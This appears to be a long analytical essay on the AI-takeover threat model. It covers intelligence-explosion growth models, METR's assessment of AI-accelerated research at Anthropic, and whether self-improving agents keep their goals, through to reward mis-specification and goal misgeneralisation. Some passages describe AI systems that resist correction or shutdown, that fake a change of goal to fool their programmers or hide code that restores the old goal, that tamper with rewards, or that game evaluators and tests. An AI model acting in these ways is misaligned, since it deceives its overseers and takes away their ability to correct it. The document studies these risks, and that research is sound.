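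Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. The thesis may still be true, but the example does little to support it.

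### A simple growth model

A simple equation shows what is at stake. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI system and dI/dt the speed at which it grows:

dI/dt = c × I^k

The constant c sets the general pace of growth, and k measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into it. The results below are for three values of k, with I starting at 1 and c set to 0.1.

| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
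|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

When k is below 1, each doubling of I takes longer than the last. When k is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and I grows without limit by a definite date.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date has to fail at some point, and it can fail early. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which the human population became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the total to level off at around 11 billion.

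Debate about an intelligence explosion is mostly about k, but c matters too. Thorstad points out that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. With k at 0.5 and c at 2, growth is slower than exponential, but intelligence still increases a hundredfold in nine time units. P1 therefore doesn't depend on k being 1 or more, because AI could still become superintelligent even if diminishing returns ruled out an explosion.

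### What strengthens and weakens the feedback

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines the speed of improvement as the quality-weighted design effort applied to the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. If effort grows as I^a and recalcitrance as I^d, where I is the system's intelligence, then the speed of improvement is proportional to I^k, with k = a − d.

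A more intelligent system can raise a by working faster and running more copies of itself. Suppose that each time intelligence doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers and each works twice as fast. Research effort then quadruples, so a = 2. If each unit of improvement also becomes twice as hard, d = 1 and k = 1. If it becomes four times as hard, d = 2 and k = 0, so the extra effort only keeps growth steady.

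Bostrom's example assumes that effort grows in proportion to intelligence and that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which roughly corresponds to k = 2. In Thorstad's summary, the modelled intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at month 18.

Thorstad expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, to rise because researchers make the easier discoveries first. In the 1950s, for example, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. AIs doing research would be better than humans at keeping up with a growing body of knowledge, but they would still face the harder discoveries that remain.

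Bostrom cites computer chips as evidence of falling recalcitrance, since their capacity has doubled at regular intervals for decades. Thorstad answers that the doublings took more and more work, with research productivity falling eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so each extra transistor still took far less research than before. Thorstad's stronger reply is that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

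Bottlenecks may slow even a very large research workforce. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of an algorithm's component processes can go faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Similarly, if a research project takes nine months of coding and analysis and one month of training a test model, AI that does the coding and analysis instantly still leaves the month of training. Limited computing power has a similar effect, because a million AI researchers can test only as many ideas as their computers can run. New chips require mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Bottlenecks like these lower a, so k may fall as the system improves, and explosive growth could be followed by much slower growth.

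Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power bring only modest increases in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing has led to roughly linear gains. Whether the gains are linear depends heavily on how one measures performance. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

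Thorstad accepts that an intelligence explosion may be physically possible, but argues that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't given the strong evidence it needs. His criticism was reasonable when applied to Chalmers and Bostrom, who had little data on AI systems doing AI research, but such data now exist.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

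The growth model represents intelligence as a single number, but Pinker denies that such a number exists. In his open letter, he objects to placing animals, dull humans, smart humans and superintelligence on a single scale. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

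In a reply from October 2026, Alexander argues that mental abilities tend to be correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Likewise, the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any benchmark.

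Alexander adds that Pinker's view has led to poor predictions. In 2022, AI models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there, and Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum, and a later OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

Alexander also mentions *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has several dimensions, so it may be unclear whether a tall, thin person is bigger than a short, fat one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both.

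The reply is enough to defend P1. A system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks is superintelligent by definition, and one can check this task by task without adding up the results. Alexander accepts that today's models are better than humans at some things and worse at others, but he expects them to surpass humans even in their weak areas as they improve.

The growth model needs more than a ranking, because k has a definite value only on a scale with equal steps. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that nobody has shown that intelligence can be measured on such a scale. If a system's score doubles every year, k = 1. If someone instead measures the same system by how many times its score has doubled, that number rises by one a year, and k = 0.

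Pretraining loss and benchmark results, two measures that AI companies use, can rank models differently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text before its later training, with lower values being better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of the figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better loss than its o3 (0.876 versus 0.902), but o3 scores higher on Anthropic's index of benchmark results (149 versus 137). Such differences can arise because reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability without changing the loss.

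Alexander's correlations also don't bear on Pinker's remark about experiments. Even a system that is brilliant at everything may have to wait for their results, which is one of the main reasons to expect k to fall.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

The best evidence on today's feedback loop comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main estimate, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

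METR attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a rough figure of 80%, which METR considers very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR also warns that the benchmark index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate real progress, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

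That last worry seems smaller given a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the best score on its own index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. Most of METR's comparison period therefore came after an earlier speed-up. The 2024 speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which is a reason not to credit every acceleration to self-improvement.

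Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the company as a whole. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its most capable internal model said AI made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. If the answers were accurate, they would suggest a large bottleneck. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could raise that only to about 2.2 times. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this view, which changed several times during the study.

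People still direct the research. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

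Deciding what to try next may be among the last things to automate, but models are improving at that too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is less clear. In October the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The lab's position may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant only that AI helps engineers build the next model. Writing more code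 doesn't necessarily mean making faster progress. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

None of these figures determines k. A strong feedback loop would accelerate progress, but so would a tool that doubled everyone's speed once and had no further effect. Telling them apart requires seeing whether the acceleration continues as the models improve. Forecasters therefore read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, Erdil gave a median date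 of 2040 for full automation.

The speed of recursive self-improvement depends largely on how far better algorithms can replace additional hardware. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations each. If ideas matter more than hardware, AI researchers could speed up progress without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work. An AI company with plenty of ideas could still spend most of its time waiting for the compute to test them.

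### A loop that runs through companies

In the older picture, a program makes itself more intelligent by reading and rewriting its own source code. Yudkowsky called such a program a "seed AI". At Anthropic, Claude instead helps build its successors by writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. The company then decides what to train, pays for the computers and trains a new model, which helps with the one after that. A model's abilities lie mainly in billions of numbers set by training, so it has no short program to read through and correct.

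This loop also starts earlier than Good's, which begins with a machine that already surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Claude speeds up AI research while it is still worse than people at parts of it. A company can therefore reach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which requires a machine to improve itself alone, so P1 can be true even if no machine ever rewrites itself without human help.

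Other parts of the threat model also weaken if the self-improvement loop runs through a company instead of a single machine. A program that became superintelligent overnight in a basement would face no rivals or inspection, whereas a company's loop takes months, leaves records and runs alongside similar loops at other companies. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects slower growth must work harder to show that one AI could take control of the world, because competitors and governments would have time to respond. This bears on P5, the claim that the system would go as far as disempowering humanity.

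How much time people would have is uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. People can also reduce their own role by handing more decisions to AI. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which self-improvement becomes fully automatic and only computing power limits its pace. Kaplan says that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

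The threat model also has to explain why a goal would persist when a company trains each successor. A machine that edits its own code can try to keep its goal, but a company may give the successor a different one, whatever the older model would have preferred.

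## Whether a self-improving system would keep its goal

The threat model depends on P3, the premise that the system keeps its goal as it improves. Without P3, a machine could start with a trivial goal and become superintelligent, but no longer have that goal by the time it was powerful enough to be dangerous. The usual defence of P3 is that the machine would want to keep its goal, which is easier to support than the claim that it would succeed.

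### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose a paperclip maximiser can either keep its goal and make 1,000 paperclips, or change its goal to making staples. If it switches, it will make 10 paperclips before the change and 5,000 staples afterwards. It evaluates both options with its present utility function, which counts only paperclips, so keeping the goal scores 1,000 and switching scores 10. It therefore keeps its goal, even though the staples would score highly under the utility function it would have after switching.

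Bostrom limits this argument to final goals. A paperclip maximiser will give up the instrumental goal of buying steel if aluminium turns out to be cheaper. Bostrom also suggests that keeping the goal may matter more to a software agent than its own survival. If an equally capable copy with the same goal takes over, deleting the original does not hinder that goal.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states two conditions for the argument. The agent must care only about maximising its utility function and be intelligent enough to foresee which actions would alter that function. The first condition is ambiguous, because "maximising its utility function" could mean getting more paperclips or getting a higher score. A machine that wanted a high score could get one by changing what it counts. The standard argument assumes that the machine values outcomes in the world, not its own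 future score.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) made this assumption precise by comparing three kinds of agent. A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how modifying itself would affect its later behaviour. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't realise that modifying itself will change what it does. In the staples example, the three agents would behave as follows.

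| Agent | Score for keeping the goal | Score for switching to staples | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1,000 | 10 | Keeps the goal |
| Hedonistic | 1,000 | 5,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 1,000 | 1,000 | Indifferent |

Setting its own utility to the maximum would serve the hedonistic agent even better than staples. Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. With a discount rate of 0.9, the highest total any agent could score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The command guarantees that total, so a hedonistic agent types it and has no further reason to play good chess.

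A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because a future self satisfied with any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The proof holds even if the agent can make any change to itself at any time, but it covers only the situations the agent's own choices lead to.

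This supports P3 for a paperclip maximiser that plans realistically. It also means that such a machine, if given the wrong goal, will resist correction for the same reason that it avoids changing its own goal. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent designed to learn its goal gradually may have an incentive to stop learning, if learning works by replacing its current utility function.

Reward tampering can also happen without a change of goal. In wireheading, as Everitt and colleagues use the term, the agent keeps its utility function but interferes with the evidence or reward it receives from outside. A machine whose goal is to maximise the reading on a paperclip counter could keep that goal for ever and tamper with the counter. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that such a machine hasn't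 abandoned its final goal, and that its makers were mistaken about what the goal was.

Tampering would undermine the paperclip scenario but wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, a hedonistic agent that has fixed its own score cares only about surviving to keep enjoying that score, and it could be hard to stop. In milder cases, the agent doesn't care whether people switch it off.

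### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take suitable means to any goal it has.

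The LessWrong discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she leaves the wall half finished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. She worked towards the goal while she had it, so it seems that she was never irrational.

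One could object that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she had to keep the goal to get one. Southan and colleagues anticipate this and call it the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means to your goal, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Someone who gives up her goal won't later fail at a goal she still has, as she would if she kept the goal but threw away her only paintbrush.

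The exception is hard to justify for an agent that cares about the wall. The critic who gave the Marian example points out that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to a goal, and that an agent can fail in this way even if it no longer has the goal when the failure occurs. The wall goes unpainted whether Marian loses the brush or the goal. The subjective desire-based theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives this reply some support. On that theory, an agent ought to do whatever would best satisfy its strongest present desires, given its beliefs, and Marian's present desire is for a blue wall two days from now.

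Other participants in the discussion put the dispute in terms of utility functions. Let U₀ be the utility function an agent has now, U_t the one it will have at a later time t, and s_t the state of the world at that time. The agent could maximise either of two sums:

Σ U₀(s_t) or Σ U_t(s_t)

The first agent, like the realistic one, protects its goal. The second, like the hedonistic one, would prefer a goal that is easier to satisfy. Southan replied that the argument does not assume either kind of agent, because an agent can judge the future by its present goal and still treat failing to achieve that goal as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

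That describes a third possible agent, one that tries not to fail at any goal it currently has. This agent has no reason to prefer achieving a goal over dropping it, because neither counts as a failure. But a paperclip maximiser counts paperclips rather than failures, including the paperclips that would exist after a change of goal, and the change would result in 990 fewer.

The timing problem therefore weakens the claim that every rational agent would preserve its goal, but it gives a paperclip maximiser no reason to drop its goal. In the discussion, Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually helps achieve it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. One participant thought such systems were likely, partly because nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI without this tendency.

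### When changing the goal serves the goal

A realistic agent keeps its goal only if keeping it serves that goal better than changing it would. Gallow describes an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one instead. The agent can't make progress toward its goal without changing that goal, so it presses the left button.

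Other agents can create a similar situation. Suppose the programmers of a paperclip maximiser fear it, and there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off. If they leave it on, it will make 1 million paperclips, so it can expect to make 100,000 on average. It could rewrite itself to care about the programmers' wishes as well, in a way they can check. They would then leave it on and it would make 400,000, so the change is an improvement by its present goal.

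A promise might not work as well. Miller and colleagues point out that a machine that only promised to look after its programmers would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and the programmers would probably see this coming. A real change of goal makes the promise credible. They give several other cases:

- Two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. An agent that has visibly made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, although two such agents would both get nothing.
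- An agent that has made itself hate giving in to blackmail is a poor target for blackmailers.
- A paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It makes itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies make green paperclips to spite it and unwittingly serve its original goal.

In each case the agent has to care how others treat it, and the others have to be able to see at least part of its utility function. The second condition is hard to meet, because the agent would do even better by only pretending to change. The machine in the first example would make 1 million paperclips if it could fool its programmers, so they have good reason to doubt any change they can't verify. It might also really change its goal but hide a program that later restores the old one.

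A machine that sincerely changes its goal can end up, after further changes, with a goal opposed to its original one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a goal that values both products equally. They then meet a powerful third machine whose goal is to maximise thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt the same goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from peace are worth more than the lost paperclips. The paperclip maximiser has voluntarily changed its goal twice, each time because the change served the goal it had then, and it now aims to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change in a way that ruled out any later change that was worse by its original goal, but that would have made it a less trustworthy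 ally.

Miller and colleagues don't expect such changes from a machine that is by far the most powerful agent around, since it needn't worry about how others treat it. In the threat model, the machine eventually becomes that powerful, but it starts out weaker. In the story that opens their paper, the paperclip maximiser changes its goal while it is still about as intelligent as a human, and by the time it can overpower humanity it no longer wants to. How much this matters depends on how long a machine spends among people who could stop it, and on whether they can read its goals, because if they can't, it has more reason to fake a change of goal than to make one.

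### Being able to keep a goal

A machine can act to preserve its goal and still lose it by accident, because each round of self-improvement might introduce a mistake. If each new version has a 99% chance of keeping the goal, the chance that the goal survives 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of surviving all 100 rounds, the chance in each round would have to be about 99.99%.

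Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical self-improving program, avoids these mistakes by requiring proof. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that one part of the program searches for such a proof while another acts in the world, and the machine switches to the new program when the search succeeds. The machine therefore has to pass up any improvement it can't prove, however promising. Nobody has built a full version.

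A deeper problem arises when the improvement affects how the machine reasons. Suppose a machine proves things in a formal system called T and wants to build a more capable successor that also uses T. It can't check all the successor's future decisions in advance, because the successor will think of plans that the machine can't. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Since both use T, the machine would have to prove the following inside T, for every statement P:

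If T proves P, then P is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this impossible for any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. According to the theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. If T guaranteed all its own proofs, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent machine therefore can't give its successor the guarantee.

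A machine can prove that a system weaker than its own is trustworthy, but not one that is equally strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on agents that build their own successors. A machine could safely build a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor would need an even weaker system for the next generation. If the first machine's system is ten levels strong and each successor loses a level, the chain ends after ten steps. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the same difficulty in a single machine that rewrites its own code, since the machine can't even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the change. One way out is to put some of its code off limits to rewriting.

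Researchers have found partial solutions. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the results up to then covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which aim for a good-enough outcome. They did not cover paperclip maximisers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and offers two new logics that remain consistent.

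None of this proves that a self-improving machine would lose its goal. The Löbian obstacle limits what a machine can prove about its successor, but the machine could still decide to build one on strong evidence. People trust colleagues and their own future selves without such proof. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out, AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning, so the systems people build don't work like Gödel machines. Their designers avoid the Löbian obstacle but also give up the guarantees that made the Gödel machine attractive.

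### An AI with its own alignment problem

The law professor Peter Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. If an AI can't be sure its improved successor will share its goal, the successor could threaten it in the same way that a superhuman AI could threaten humans. Salib claims only that self-improvement would be unattractive to such AIs, not that it would be technically difficult.

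The AI might hope to improve itself and undo the change if its goals drifted. Salib replies that the changed AI would want to preserve its new goals and would refuse to change back. This is the standard argument for goal preservation, applied to the drifted goals instead of the original ones.

Salib's argument also depends on whether AIs can understand the risks of self-improvement before they are able to do it. In an interview with Lawfare, he said that if they can, the danger should be lower than in the standard story. An AI that learned to improve itself first might change its goal without noticing the risk.

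Salib's argument works less well for a paperclip maximiser than for most other agents. Suppose a maximiser expects to make 1 million paperclips without improving itself. An improved version would make 1 billion if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of keeping the goal is above 0.1%. A machine that wanted only ten paperclips, and was already nearly sure of having them, would refuse the same gamble even if it would very likely keep its goal. The argument would then apply mainly to machines with modest goals, which have less reason to seize power anyway, rather than to the ones that people fear most.

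A maximiser might still delay an upgrade. Suppose it would make 1 billion paperclips if it upgraded now and kept its goal, but has only a 50% chance of keeping it. Upgrading now would then yield an expected 500 million paperclips. If a year of studying the problem would raise the chance to 99% and reduce its eventual output by only 1%, waiting would yield an expected 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 billion, or about 980 million. It should wait, unless a rival might overtake it in the meantime. Competition gives AI companies a similar reason to build systems they can't reliably align, which is some evidence that understanding the danger isn't enough to stop an intelligent agent from going ahead.

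Some improvements also carry much less risk. A machine can run on faster chips or copy itself exactly without changing the part that determines its goal. An AI's reluctance to build a successor matters only if the AI, and not a company, makes that decision.

People sometimes hope to exploit an AI's ability to modify itself, for instance by tricking it into believing that it wants a wonderful future, so that it rewrites itself to fit the belief. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call this idea fairly foolish. They think that turning completely alien goals into good ones may be about as hard as building an aligned AI from scratch, and that an AI able to do it reliably would probably notice the trick.

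### Whether a simple goal is easier to hand on

If a simple goal were much easier to pass on to a successor than a complex one, a paperclip maximiser could safely improve itself while an AI with human-like values was still checking whether its successor would share them. AIs with the simplest goals would then have an advantage in any race to superintelligence.

This argument has some merit, because a machine with one goal doesn't have to preserve a balance between many. It may also know its goal better than people know theirs. Bostrom suggests that humans often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. He also notes that when part of a utility function takes a lot of resources to store and rarely affects a decision, an agent has reason to delete it, so a complex goal could become simpler just to save resources.

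How much a simple goal helps a self-improving system keep that goal depends on how the system stores it. If the goal is a separate piece of code, the system can copy a million lines to its successor about as reliably as one, though one line is easier to check. If the goal is spread through billions of numbers set by training, there is no line to copy, and "maximise paperclips" may be as hard to locate as a concern for justice. A goal that is short in English may also need reinterpreting whenever the system's understanding of matter changes. The easiest goals to pass on are those with an exact formal test, such as finding a proof that Lean accepts.

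An error in copying a goal can also do more damage when the system has only one. Suppose an AI has ten goals and its successor inherits nine. The successor may neglect the tenth completely, but it could still achieve much of what the original aimed for. If a paperclip maximiser's successor inherits a slightly different definition of a paperclip, it may fill its factories with objects that are worthless under the original goal. A maximiser therefore has to copy its goal very accurately, even if it has less to copy.

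The difference between the two results hardly matters for people. P3 requires the machine to keep its original goal, but the danger requires only that the final version has a goal that leaves people out. A machine that set out to make paperclips and ended up making squiggles would have failed by its original standards, but it would still want the Earth's iron just as much.

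## How goals arise in trained AI systems

In the older picture of AI, a programmer writes down the system's goal, for instance as a utility function that counts paperclips. Developers no longer work this way, which makes it harder to defend P6, the premise that existing methods can produce a paperclip maximiser.

Companies now first train a language model to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the model to produce more of the answers and actions that score well. The score, or reward, may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Nobody enters a final goal at any stage. Developers can tell the finished model what to do, but whether it is disposed to do so depends on the billions of numbers set by training.

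### Two routes to a wrong goal

Reward mis-specification means training a system on a measure that differs from what its makers want. Popov and colleagues (2017) give an early example in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm almost never managed this by chance, so they added smaller rewards for the intermediate steps: 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for lifting it, compared with 1 for the finished stack. The arm earned the lifting reward once the brick was 3 cm above the table, which they expected to happen only if the arm was holding it. But in one version they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the point was on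 the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

Having people judge the results doesn't always prevent a system from learning the wrong behavior. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought the hand was grasping it. They add that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a worse one would miss, so mistakes in the reward matter more as algorithms improve.

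*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) lists three ways a reward can be wrong. Suppose a city wants an AI to manage traffic so that journeys are short and accidents rare. The reward could count both but give accidents too little weight. It could use average speed as a stand-in for journey time. Or it could measure the right things only on main roads, so the AI moves traffic jams to side streets.

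In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. This can happen even when the reward is correct. In another early experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them wasted time.

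*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game to explain why the agent's training could hardly have revealed the problem. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent whose goal is to collect keys behaves much like one whose goal is to open chests, because both need all three keys. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the first agent makes long detours for keys it can't use.

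More varied training often fixes such mistakes. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end, and it usually ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Similarly, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022), an agent that could pick up shields against monsters learned not to chase shields for their own sake if its training included periods with no monsters. But developers have to know or guess which features of the training to vary.

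These experiments show that training can produce a goal nobody chose. The goals were simple, but so were the agents and their worlds. Even the agent in the coin game didn't have one goal stored in one place, because the part that chose moves learned to favour a direction while the part that predicted rewards learned to favour a location.

### What training might leave in a large model

Training might give a model the goal of getting reward for its own sake. Developers train a model on many kinds of task, and working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them, whereas knowing how to repair a database helps with only a few. A comment on the LessWrong post *Physics of RL* gives this as a reason why varied training might favour reward-seeking, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to others. A reward-seeking model would be closer to P6 than any other that researchers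 expect from present methods, because "get as much reward as possible" is a short, single goal with no upper limit.

Turner argued against this expectation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens habits such as picking up any rubbish it sees. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no particular urge to press it, because thoughts about the button never earned it a reward. It even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to care about buttons and neglect rubbish. On this view, training produces many motives that are active in different situations, and wanting reward isn't one of the main ones.

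*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner's essay is about algorithms that adjust a system's behaviour directly, but some others choose actions by predicting how much reward each will bring.

Turner concedes in a later post on his website, TurnTrout, that reward-seeking is more likely than he thought in 2022. A language model already has a concept of reward when reward-based training starts, so the training can strengthen its existing thoughts about reward. But he still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. Models often exploit loopholes, for instance by storing the answers to a test instead of writing a working program. Turner doesn't count this as evidence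 against his view, because a model can cheat at a task without caring about the number its trainers record as reward.

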